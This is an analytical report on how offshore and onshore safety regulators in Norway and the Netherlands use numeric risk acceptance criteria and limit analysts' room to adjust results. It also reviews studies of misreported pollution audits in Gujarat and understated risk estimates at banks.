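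Another argument for numeric requirements is practical. A large project has many contractors, and each needs to know what its part must achieve. Abrahamsen and colleagues consider this a strong reason, but they show how such requirements can waste money. Suppose that a system of ten parts must work with a probability of 0.90, and the company therefore requires 0.99 from each part (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.904). If nine of the parts almost never fail, the tenth could be much less reliable than 0.99 and the system would still meet its target. The contractor for the tenth part may nevertheless spend heavily on an unnecessary improvement to reach 0.99, or look for assumptions that produce 0.99 on paper.

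### Whether an argument is easier to check than a number

Both sides claim that their approach makes decisions easier to check. Vinnem believes that a regime without limits would be less transparent and would give companies more room to manipulate the arguments for the development they prefer. Abrahamsen and colleagues agree that a number makes it clear what a company has to achieve, but point out that this clarity is partly an illusion. Specialists disagree about what counts as losing a main safety function, and even about what a probability of 1 in 10,000 means.

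In the review's example of a qualitative criterion, the company would have to argue that the risk is no higher than the industry's established level. It would base this on an overall assessment of possible events, their consequences and probability, the barriers against them, the strength of knowledge, and the platform's robustness. The table applies the criterion to an imaginary new platform and an existing one, with invented figures for how many times in 10,000 years they would lose a main safety function.

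| Cause | Existing platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ship collision | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With these figures, the new platform is slightly safer overall. Without them, the company can say only that the risk of an explosion is somewhat higher and the risk of a collision somewhat lower, which does not show which platform is safer. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not work in practice in such a case unless the company can show that the increase in explosion risk is negligible. A company that wants to build the platform will naturally argue that it is. It can also choose an unusually dangerous platform for the comparison.

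The total of 0.8 depends on estimates that an analyst could have chosen to get a favourable result. But a regulator who has seen many analyses can compare the inputs. If a consultant used an ignition probability of 0.01 for nine platforms that passed easily and 0.008 for a similar one that would otherwise have failed, the regulator can ask why. Verbal judgements are much harder to compare, because one consultant may describe both 0.01 and 0.008 as "low" and another may describe neither that way. Vinnem remarks that it is easy to disagree with the result of an overall assessment but much harder to show where in the assessment the disagreement lies. He expects that the regulator would need considerably more staff to handle such assessments properly, and that companies would find it hard to predict what the regulator would approve.

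On the other hand, more people can follow a written argument than a numerical one. Managers and union representatives could easily discuss a written rule about insulating the seventh riser, for example. Numeric limits can also make a regulator lazy. Abrahamsen and colleagues observe that officials find limits convenient because they can simply point out that the company has met them. An official who does this will not notice that the ignition probability has changed.

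Specialists with time and access to the assumptions can therefore check a number more easily than a written argument, while the reverse is true for almost everyone else. Specialists have a better chance of finding favourable adjustments, because these are made in the assumptions. A regulator can require the company both to calculate the risk and to explain in plain language which assumptions decide whether the platform passes.

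It matters at least as much whether anyone checks the companies' work. In an earlier paper, Vinnem studied two Norwegian development projects and found that the regulator's comments on the plans were very short and mentioned none of the uncertainties in the chosen concepts. Significant uncertainties emerged later that the companies had not dealt with before submitting the plans. Vinnem allows that the regulator may have raised the uncertainties in private. Two projects is a small sample, but Vinnem examined actual documents, which is rare in this debate.

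The evidence about manipulation itself is weaker on both sides. The annex to the 2020 review relies on Deming, and Vinnem relies on a few unnamed decisions that probably had economic reasons. Those decisions also fit his conclusion less well than he suggests, because the companies made them while numeric limits were in force, and the limits did not prevent this kind of manipulation. Perhaps the limits were too slack to affect the decisions, in which case his examples show what companies do when they are free to argue as they like, but nobody can tell without knowing the projects.

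### Four options for the regulations

The regulator then asked for a comparison of the possible changes, which Aven and colleagues delivered in December 2023. Three of the four options come from the 2020 review, and the fourth is Vinnem's. The table shows what each would involve and some of the advantages and disadvantages the comparison lists.

| Option | What the regulations would require | Advantages | Disadvantages |
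|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General principles only | no numeric criteria, but a good understanding of risk, robust designs and continuing efforts to reduce risk | suits new technology; lets companies weigh all considerations; makes managers responsible | harder to see why a company made a decision; depends on skill and good intentions; large change to the rules |
| 2. Intermediate solution | some criteria set by the state, such as 1 in 10,000, but none that companies must set themselves | between options 1 and 3 | between options 1 and 3 |
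| 3. Current rules with better methods | companies still set criteria but have to justify them, and take more account of uncertainty | transparent and consistent; familiar to everyone; little change | keeps safety at its present level; results often arrive after the decisions |
| 4. Stricter criteria | the state decides how strict the companies' criteria must be and tightens them over time; better records of ALARP | encourages improvement; easy to explain to outsiders | may turn into a "game" about numbers; hard to use for new technology; different requirements for each platform |

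The project group graded every option on more than a dozen points, using five colours from "large advantage" to "large disadvantage". It did not calculate an overall score, because that would have required deciding which points matter most. It found no option clearly better or worse than the others. Aven and colleagues note that this could be an argument for keeping the current approach, since any large change takes time and carries its own risks. They add that someone who gives more weight to certain points could reasonably prefer another option.

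Three of the group's four members had also worked on the 2020 review, and the group openly says that its grades reflect its view of risk. Another group might have graded the options differently, and option 4 would have done better if the group had believed that there is an objective risk that analysts can estimate precisely. Even so, the group agrees with Vinnem about transparency. It writes that the reasons for decisions would be harder to understand under option 1, and that numeric criteria help with consistency. It also observes that the more a system relies on trust, the easier it is to exploit, and that criteria can serve as a form of control. This is close to the principal-agent argument, which the 2020 review had described as not very relevant to Norway.

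The group usually graded option 2 between options 1 and 3, which may underrate it. The option would remove the FAR limits, which companies meet without effort, and keep the 1-in-10,000 rule, which affects how they build platforms. Because the two kinds of limit have such different effects, removing only the FAR limits is not halfway between keeping and abolishing everything. Vinnem describes a similar option as little more than a formal version of what already happens on existing platforms. He still ranks it below options 3 and 4, partly because it is unclear how the rule applies to unmanned platforms, where a limit on the risk to people might be needed most.

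The warning about a "game" is the clearest statement in the comparison that strict limits could encourage manipulation. This prediction is untested because Norwegian companies have never had to meet FAR limits that became stricter over time. Aven and colleagues also worry that such limits would improve the worst platforms but hold back the best, by directing money towards whatever lowers the calculated risk. To reduce the danger, Vinnem proposes addressing the limits early, in the plan for development and operation that a company must submit before it develops a new field. The plan, which is the only document in the process that the authorities formally approve, would have to state the company's limits, justify them and explain how the company will revise them once the platform is in operation.

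Early approval would make it harder to choose a limit that the finished design is certain to meet, but would not remove the temptation to adjust the analysis afterwards. Aven and colleagues point out that under option 4 a company might make the important decisions before discovering that it cannot meet the criteria, and changing the design at that point is expensive.

To see whether the best option depends on the situation, the group considered four cases:

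- choosing a concept for an unmanned platform that workers visit by ship;
- designing explosion walls;
- extending the life of an old platform;
- carrying out a maintenance job.

It found numeric criteria hardest to use for the new concept, because little is known about it, and somewhat easier to use for the explosion walls, where it considered the knowledge strong. The judgment about the walls may be too optimistic. The example of the wall on the imaginary platform showed that analysts can know enough to make a useful calculation and still have enough freedom to choose the result when a design is close to the limit.

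The two sides partly agree. The 2020 review recommends that, if the current rules remain, the regulator should consider requiring companies to justify the criteria they choose and should examine which criteria the state ought to set. Vinnem also wants companies to justify their criteria, and he wants the regulator to reject limits that are too weak. He thinks the regulator could start by changing how it supervises companies, which would take a few months, whereas new regulations would probably take several years. He advised against large changes before 2030, because favourable tax rules had led companies to plan many new projects, which might be among the last on the Norwegian shelf.

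In its summary of the comparison, Havtil says that all the options have positive and negative aspects, and it does not choose between them. Its further work on the criteria includes considering how to formulate the requirements.

The regulator may not fully control the outcome. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that companies could keep using their present limits even if the rules no longer required them, and the authorities would then have no say in how strict those limits were. Practice can also change without a change in the regulations. Aven and colleagues expected a new version of the industry standard NORSOK Z-013 in 2024, based on the thinking behind option 2, in which a company either meets a few fixed criteria or argues that its platform is no more dangerous than those already in use.

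## Two ways of limiting the analyst's choices

The 2024 version of NORSOK Z-013 allows companies to skip the full risk calculation for familiar designs, which leaves analysts fewer assumptions to adjust. For land-use planning around hazardous plants, Dutch law keeps both the calculation and the numeric limit, and instead restricts analysts by prescribing how to calculate, including which software to use.

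### The Dutch limit

The Dutch limit on individual risk is 1 in a million a year, a hundred times stricter than the British upper limit for the public. It applies to places, so the analyst calculates the yearly probability that someone who stayed at a given spot all the time, without protection, would die in an accident at the plant. The points where this probability is 1 in a million form a contour on the map, and vulnerable buildings such as homes and schools have to be outside it. Because this imaginary person never leaves, a company cannot lower the result by assuming that the neighbours are often away. Some British operators lowered their results in a similar way by counting the danger on unmanned platforms only for the days when people were there.

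Vinnem thinks the Netherlands may have criteria for onshore plants as explicit as Norway's offshore ones, but finds the comparison only partly relevant because the Dutch limits protect the plants' neighbours in a densely populated country. A Dutch limit can easily be binding, since a small shift in the risk contour may determine whether a street of houses can be built.

A contour is a fair basis for such decisions only if different analysts would draw it in about the same place, and European benchmark exercises showed that they would not. In the EU's ASSURANCE project, around 2000, seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store, and their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude. The teams that worked with probabilities ranked the accidents fairly similarly. That is enough for choosing which danger to tackle first, but applying a fixed limit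 requires reliable estimates of the frequencies themselves.

Suppose the calculated risk around a plant falls tenfold every 150 metres. Two teams whose estimates of accident frequency differ by a factor of 100 would draw the same risk contour 300 metres apart. A plant owner and a housing developer could each hire a competent, honest team and get opposite answers, and either could look for a team whose usual methods give the answer they want.

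### What the Dutch method fixes and leaves open

The National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) manages the prescribed methods. Each consists of a software program and a manual, as RIVM's *Risk calculation methods* explains. The program for hazardous plants is Safeti-NL. Its manual was RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2009) until a set of modules called the Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid ("calculation rules for environmental safety") replaced it.

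The limit is now set in a decree, the Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving, under the planning act that took effect in January 2024. A separate regulation designates Safeti-NL and four of the modules for calculating the distance, according to RIVM's *Wijzigingen Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid* (2024). The government amended that regulation in December 2024 to introduce a new version of the software and revised modules from January 2025.

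RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020) contains model parameters and failure frequencies, and *Module II* (2025) sets out accident scenarios for each type of installation. For a propane tank, these scenarios cover the tanker lorry, the unloading, the storage tank and the explosion when a tank of pressurised liquid bursts. The analyst for the imaginary oil platform could choose between an ignition probability of 0.01 and one of 0.008, but a Dutch analyst takes most such figures from the rules and would have to be open about any departure from them.

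The company still supplies the data about its plant, such as the size of the tank, the pressure in it and the number of deliveries. If it reports 20 propane deliveries a year instead of 40, the calculated risk from unloading halves, but an inspector can check that figure by counting deliveries. The company also decides the layout. If it moves the unloading point away from the nearest houses, the risk contour moves too, and the actual risk to the people in those houses falls.

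Unusual installations are harder to check, because the analyst must decide which type they belong to and which scenarios apply. The rules cannot cover everything, so a draft of the module for chemical pipelines, RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module V* (2025), tells analysts to calculate "according to current insights" where the module is insufficient. In those cases, the analyst regains much of the freedom the rules were meant to remove.

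The method also makes checking easier. Safeti-NL has about 200 licence holders, mainly consultancies and regional environmental agencies, according to a government consultation form, *Beleidskompasformulier voor internetconsultatie*. An official at one of these agencies can therefore run the company's input through the same program and check whether it produces the same contour.

### Agreement on a number that may be wrong

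A prescribed method makes analysts agree whether or not the result is right. If the rules put the failure frequency of a hose ten times too low, every consultancy in the country will make the same error, and a second analysis will repeat it. When seven teams disagreed about the ammonia store, officials could at least see how uncertain the answer was. Aven's objection that a number may rest on weak knowledge applies here as much as in Norway.

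The switch to the new software showed how much the contour depends on the model. RIVM had the consultancy AVIV recalculate the risk for a sample of 59 companies. According to RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024), the calculated risk did not rise in most cases, but the contour grew for 19 companies, and the change in the calculation alone brought one vulnerable building inside a contour.

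AVIV had to use version 8.8 because 9.2 was not yet available. RIVM and the supplier, DNV, had agreed that 9.2 would contain no new models and that contour areas in the test cases would differ by less than 10 per cent, except where DNV corrected errors. Adding 10 per cent to the area of a circular contour with a radius of 300 metres moves the line outward by about 15 metres. AVIV also checked what would happen if the 19 enlarged contours grew by another 10 per cent, and found that one more vulnerable building would fall inside them. Towns and companies need this stability to plan, but it also makes a better model very awkward to introduce if that model would move many contours by 100 metres.

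Honest refinements are hard to tell from favourable adjustments, and prescribing the method deals with this by preventing analysts from making either. In March 2025, users of the method asked whether the standard modelling suited liquid hydrogen tanks of more than 5,000 cubic metres, because the calculations produced flames on the order of kilometres long. According to the minutes (RIVM, 2025), the institute asked for a more specific question at the next meeting so that it could look into how the model handled this. In Norway, a consultant with the same doubts could have used another model.

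Anyone proposing a change to the Dutch method has to justify it in a report. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* sets out the requirements, and the ministry formally adopts any change. This is slow, but unlike a revision within a single project, a new failure frequency applies to every plant, including those where it raises the risk, so a company cannot use it only after failing the limit. An industry could still lobby for lower frequencies, but it would have to publish its arguments.

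RIVM acknowledges that the method is not suitable for everything. In *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL*, Uijt de Haag (2026) describes its scope, main assumptions and limitations so that users can judge where it is less suitable or unsuitable. This helps a consultant assessing an unusual plant, but the consultant's client may prefer whichever judgement gives the smaller risk contour.

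### The 2015 proposal to stop routine checks

The Norwegian industry also wanted to stop treating every analysis as a new problem, but it concluded that many of the calculations were unnecessary. In December 2015 a working group published its proposals in a Norwegian Oil and Gas memo, *Enhanced risk assessment and management*. Most of the group's members came from oil companies. Terje Aven and Willy Røed also took part, and both later worked on the 2020 review.

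The group complained mainly that results came too late, because the models had become so detailed that they required information that did not yet exist when key project decisions were made. Analysts also re-examined "everything" each time, although the industry had 20 to 30 years of experience with fires, explosions and the designs that withstand them.

The memo proposed using assessments suited to how much is known instead of detailed calculations and checks against the fatal accident rate (FAR) and the 1-in-10,000 limit. It divided designs into "standard", "standard+" and "novel". In development projects, engineers would design for "worst credible events", which they could choose without calculating their probability. The group recognised that this might require changes to the regulations.

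Unlike the memo, Samdal's slides *Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift*, from about 2021, come close to alleging manipulation. Samdal, a safety adviser at Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, describes the traditional attitude to acceptance criteria as black-and-white thinking with little awareness of uncertainty. In Samdal's account, people see the criteria as "playing with numbers" and aim to get over the finishing line. This is an insider's brief impression of a whole industry, and Samdal was promoting the alternative, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone adjusted a result. It does show that the suspicion is not confined to academics.

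### How a validity envelope works

The companies developed the proposal further in a joint industry project, RISP (Risk informed decision support in development projects). Seven operators paid for the work. Consultants and an engineering company carried it out, mainly in 2018 and 2019, with the regulator as an observer. *JIP* (Samdal, 2023) collects the project's reports and later additions.

RISP gives engineers simple design rules. For example, a platform's structure has to withstand a head-on collision at 4 metres per second with the largest supply vessel that approaches it. In a riser fire, the structure has to hold while people evacuate, for 60 minutes by default or, preferably, for a time calculated for that installation. Engineers can apply such rules early and should not need to reopen the decision later.

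Each rule has a validity envelope, a set of conditions that a design must meet before anyone may use the rule. The general conditions are that the concept is proven, the causes and effects of accidents are well understood, and the design follows the industry's safety standard, NORSOK S-001. Other conditions apply to one hazard in one area, so a module may be inside the envelope for fires but outside it for explosions.

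In *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap*, Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025) list the kinds of condition set by, for example, the explosion method RispEx. The table applies these to an imaginary module, with invented figures.

| Condition | Envelope | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | natural | natural |
| Contents | natural gas only | natural gas only |
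| Longest side | at most 60 metres | 58 metres |
| Open share of the outer boundary | at least 50 per cent | 52 per cent |

The module qualifies, so the engineers can use the simple method for the explosion load as long as the module continues to meet the conditions. If someone later adds a wall to shelter workers from the wind and the open share falls to 45 per cent, the module no longer qualifies and needs further study.

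A list of conditions can miss the one feature that makes a design dangerous. RISP therefore requires an extended hazard review called HAZAN, in which specialists from all the relevant disciplines go through five steps:

1. They look for anything unusual about the design, such as poor ventilation or an odd module shape, and about the location, such as a nearby shipping lane.
2. They identify the hazards, with their possible causes and consequences.
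3. They judge how strong their knowledge is, by asking whether the assumptions will hold, how well they understand the phenomena, how good the data are and whether experts agree.
4. They check every combination of hazard and area against the envelope.
5. They decide whether to use the simple rules or order special studies.

The first step responds to a pattern that the project saw in accident investigations, where some special feature of a system turned out to have been an important cause of the accident. In some cases people had noticed the feature beforehand, assessed it, concluded that it added little or no risk, and carried on. HAZAN is meant to identify such features early, but it could fail in the same way, since the people in those cases had also done an assessment.

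### What happens to the 1-in-10,000 rule

Under RISP, the project team argues that a new platform complies indirectly with the 1-in-10,000 limit because similar existing platforms comply and the new one is at least as robust. Nobody calculates how often the new platform will lose a main safety function.

This argument is only as reliable as the old analyses. If an analyst once lowered an ignition probability to get a weak wall approved, that wall may now be part of the experience used to justify the next one. RISP reduces this danger by recommending cautious loads that are supposed to include a margin, unlike the load at exactly 1 in 10,000 in a traditional analysis.

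The rules still depend on estimated probabilities. Escape routes, for example, have to be designed for a process fire fed by a leak of 30 kilograms per second. The project estimates that larger initial fires occur 0.7 times in 10,000 years in a large process module. If the true frequency were one and a half times as high, or 1.05 in 10,000 years, fires beyond the design basis would by themselves exceed the limit in every such module. As with the Dutch failure frequencies, an individual project can no longer adjust the estimate in its own favour, but an error in the estimate would affect every project.

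It therefore matters whether outsiders can examine the basis for the rules. The project's own standards included reporting disagreements between experts and making the assumptions available for review. According to its main report, the project did not document the disagreements and only partly documented the basis. It also had not worked out how to keep the models up to date, and it had postponed talking to the unions. Later reports filled some of the gaps, including the one for explosions.

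### Claiming that a design is familiar

An analyst who can no longer adjust an ignition probability may still be able to classify the design so that it fits. Suppose louvres, which let some air through, cover 20 per cent of the imaginary module's boundary. If the team counts them as open, the open share is 52 per cent and the module qualifies. If it counts them as closed, the share is 32 per cent and the project faces months of extra analysis. Precise definitions can settle a case like this, and an outsider can measure the louvres on the drawings. Claims that a concept is "proven" or that its hazards are "well understood" are much harder to check.

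The pressure can also lead a company to take a design outside the envelope. The RISP report predicts that many projects will challenge the design requirements to save money, and will turn to other risk assessment methods when they do. A company can then compare the two methods. Suppose RispEx gives a design load of 0.9 bar, and a full analysis is equally likely to give 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 1.1 bar, depending on the consultant's models and assumptions.

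| What the company does | Average design load |
|---|---|
| Always uses the simple method | 0.9 bar |
| Always uses the full analysis | 0.8 bar |
| Obtains both and uses the lower | 0.75 bar |

Letting a company choose between the methods after seeing both results leads to weaker walls than either method alone, even if every calculation is honest. This is the same bias as rerunning an analysis until it passes. RISP requires additional documentation from anyone who goes below its recommended load, which helps, but the company would already have a full analysis to submit. A better safeguard would be to make the company choose its method before it sees either result.

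### The "good enough" objection

Vinnem's objection would hold even if every company applied the envelopes honestly. Norwegian regulations require continuous improvement, and he thinks RISP may build on the idea that a solution that has proved good enough doesn't need to be better. A traditional risk analysis usually ends by recommending ways to reduce risk, and a team that has confirmed its design is familiar has less reason to look for them.

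When Vinnem raised this objection with the project's leaders, they replied that risk reduction and continuous improvement get no less attention in RISP than in traditional analyses. They also conceded, to some extent, that these goals get too little attention in traditional analyses. The comparison is fair, especially if traditional analyses are done after the design is settled. But it does not answer the objection, because a method meant to replace a poor practice should improve on it.

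The project's own reports partly support Vinnem. They aim for "at least" the present level of safety and describe extra studies to reduce risk further as optional. One of them concedes that the method will to some extent be "a conservation of known designs". But a company that spends less time proving that an ordinary wall is acceptable has more time for the new parts of the platform. Whether it uses the time that way depends on the company, and Vinnem has little confidence in newer companies.

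### What the 2024 standard adopted

NORSOK Z-013:2024 adopts the simplified methods, the envelopes and the extended hazard review, and keeps the full probabilistic methods. Sandøy (2024), the head of the working group, stresses companies' freedom to choose the level of detail in the slides presenting the standard, *NORSOK Z-013:2024*, and jokingly divides companies into "RISP-ians" and "probabilists". The comparison of the regulator's four options had predicted that the new standard would reflect the intermediate one. The 1-in-10,000 rule remains in the regulations.

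Several provisions limit how a company can use this freedom. It must justify its method, show that the design is inside the method's envelope, document its assumptions and assess how critical each one is. Besides comparing the result with acceptance criteria, it must now consider whether the risk is ALARP and document the evaluation and the measures. This partly addresses Vinnem's objection.

The standard also partly resembles the Dutch approach. A new annex gives methods for calculating how long leaks last, how gas spreads and how it ignites, and an updated annex defines the loads at which a main safety function counts as lost. A company that follows them has less room to choose a convenient ignition probability or its own definition of a loss. But the standard is only one recognised way of meeting the regulations, and Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues note that companies may use methods other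 than those it describes for typical accidents.

Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues welcome most of the changes, but point out that there is very little scientific guidance on how to judge whether a new design is at least as safe as a familiar one. Fire engineers make similar comparisons between buildings and a reference design that the authorities have already accepted. The same difficulty had come up in the 2020 review, with a platform that was better than its predecessor in one respect and worse in another. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues leave the question of how companies apply the new standard to future research.

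### Comparing the remedies

The two approaches stop different kinds of adjustment and have different costs.

| | Prescribed Dutch method | Norwegian envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices it removes | models, failure frequencies and many scenarios | probabilities for designs that fit |
| Choices that remain | plant data, and how to treat unusual installations | whether the design fits, and whether to use the simple or the full method |
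| Cost in accuracy | an error in the rules affects every plant | nobody calculates the platform's own risk, and old errors can carry over |
| Cost in improvement | a new safety measure may not count until the rules recognise it | familiar designs have an advantage over new and possibly safer ones |

The Dutch method is better at preventing companies from adjusting the analysis in their favour, mainly because they cannot opt out of it when they dislike the result. The inputs it leaves open are mostly facts about the plant, and the authorities have the same software as the companies. In Norway, the company chooses the method and decides whether its design fits, and no authority has to approve the analysis.

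But the Dutch approach would be hard to copy offshore. It works best for equipment that exists in large numbers, such as propane tanks, where common failure frequencies make sense. An explosion on a platform depends heavily on how the module is arranged, so a standard figure could be badly wrong. Envelopes suit modules that resemble many others. Norwegian companies still need the full analysis for the rest, which leaves analysts the most freedom on the designs they know least about.

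## Where misreporting has been measured: emissions audits and bank risk models

Accident records can hardly show whether offshore analysts use this freedom to get the results they want, because ignited leaks are too rare to prove an estimate wrong. In two other fields, researchers could check the reported figures. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must keep their pollution below fixed limits, and a second inspector can repeat a reading a few days later. Banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and with tens of thousands of loans it takes only a year or two to see whether the estimates were too low.

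### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in which the factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

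The researchers and the regulator ran a trial with all 473 factories in two industrial regions that seemed to need such an audit. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the system in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
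- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories. The auditors did not know that their readings might be checked, and the results had no effect on their pay.

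### Bunching below the limit

The clearest results are for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, which have a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Usual system: between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system: between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 39% | 14% |

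Under the usual system, nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were in a narrow band just below the limit. Repeat readings were much more spread out, and most were above the limit. They would have bunched in the same place if the bunching had an innocent explanation, such as factories spending just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator setting the limit at a level that most factories could just meet.

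The repeat readings also included more very low values than the audits, so some auditors had reported clean factories as dirtier than they were, which no client would have paid them to do. Duflo and colleagues suggest that part of the bunching arose because writing down a figure slightly below the limit was less work than taking a proper sample.

Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings under the usual system met the limit. The share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. Factories knew audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters properly on the day, and an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the colleges did later. This can explain only a small part of the gap, because factories in the reformed system also knew the dates, and the gap there was only about 5 points.

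The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from bringing in auditors who were more honest.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system. The fall was mainly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings that met the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a rise that could have been due to chance.

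The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 per cent of its responses were severe, meaning a closure notice or an order to cut off the factory's electricity or water. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, more than 70 per cent were severe. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting accurately and had little reason to clean up. Accurate figures reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

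Both groups faced the same legal limits throughout the trial, yet misreporting fell sharply in one of them. A fixed limit is therefore not enough to cause widespread misreporting, which also depends on who pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the work. But the trial cannot show that limits are harmless, because every factory had one. The limit influenced what auditors reported, since they put their invented readings just below it. Without a limit, a factory would have had less reason to want a false reading, but the regulator would have had no clear violation to punish.

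Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

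### Default estimates at German banks

Banks, like offshore analysts, report probabilities, whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported measurements. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, meaning their owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. A lower probability means the bank needs less capital for the loan. The supervisor has to approve each model, but the bank's staff design and run it.

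In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that used such models, from 2008 to 2012. The supervisor approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans while the older, fixed requirements still applied to the rest. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups of loans.

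| | Loans where the estimate affected capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates of default rates were too low only for loans where a low estimate reduced the capital the bank needed. If the banks had used actual default rates for those loans, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

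The two groups of loans went to different mixes of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a company borrows from two banks, and only one has switched that part of its lending to the new rules. Both banks estimate the chance that the company defaults within a year. The estimates made under the new rules, which affected capital, were 22 to 29 per cent lower. If the bank under the old rules put the probability at 0.38 per cent, the other would typically report between 0.27 and 0.30 per cent. For a typical company, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. In proportion, the difference between the banks is slightly larger than the change in ignition probability from 0.01 to 0.008 that brought the imaginary platform under its limit.

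Several findings make honest error an unlikely explanation. The same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans in those years, so unexpected defaults from the financial crisis are unlikely to explain the gap. The supervisor tended to approve the better models first, so the estimates that affected capital should have been the more accurate ones. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose defaults they underestimated, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. The underestimation was greatest where it was most profitable, including at banks short of capital.

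However, the banks do not seem to have lowered their existing estimates, since the estimate for a borrower did not change significantly when its loan came under the new rules. The bias was larger in new lending. Among loans whose capital requirements depended on the estimates, banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for those made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud or explicit manipulation. They think the new rules made the models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives, much as Goodhart's law predicts. One possible reason is that a bank has less incentive to record bad news about a borrower, such as doubts about the management, when doing so would increase its capital requirement.

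Comparing successive drafts of an offshore risk analysis would catch only some favourable adjustments. It would reveal that an analyst lowered the ignition probability after the design failed to meet the risk limit, but not that an analyst chose low figures from the start because everyone on the project wanted the design to pass.

### Trading losses larger than the estimate

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate 0.63 times a quarter on average. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a larger value. If losses exceed the estimate more often, the estimate was probably too low.

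Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these excess losses in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, so over the whole period the banks did not understate their risk. But it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, then rose to 1.52 in the crisis years from 2007 to 2009.

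Losses may exceed banks' estimates more often in a crisis simply because markets move more than the models predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore controlled for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded the estimate 1.17 more times during that quarter. From this result and some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20 per cent.

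A hypothetical example shows why a bank might underreport its risk. Suppose its true value at risk is $50 million a day and it reports $40 million. The rules of the time set the capital requirement by multiplying the daily figure by the square root of ten, to scale it to ten days, and then by at least 3. With a multiplier of 3, underreporting cuts the requirement from $474 million to about $380 million. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the bank's losses will exceed the reported figure about twice a quarter on average, compared with 0.63 times if it had reported the true figure.

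The supervisor counts these excess losses over the past year and may increase the multiplier.

| Excess losses in a year | Zone | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 3 | none |
| 5 to 9 | yellow | between 3 and 4 | the bank has to show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | red | 4 | the supervisor may forbid the use of the model |

With about eight excess losses a year, the bank in the example would be in the yellow zone. A multiplier of 3.75 would cancel its saving, because 40 × 3.75 = 50 × 3. But the penalty comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise money, so the saving is worth most to a bank that is short of capital now.

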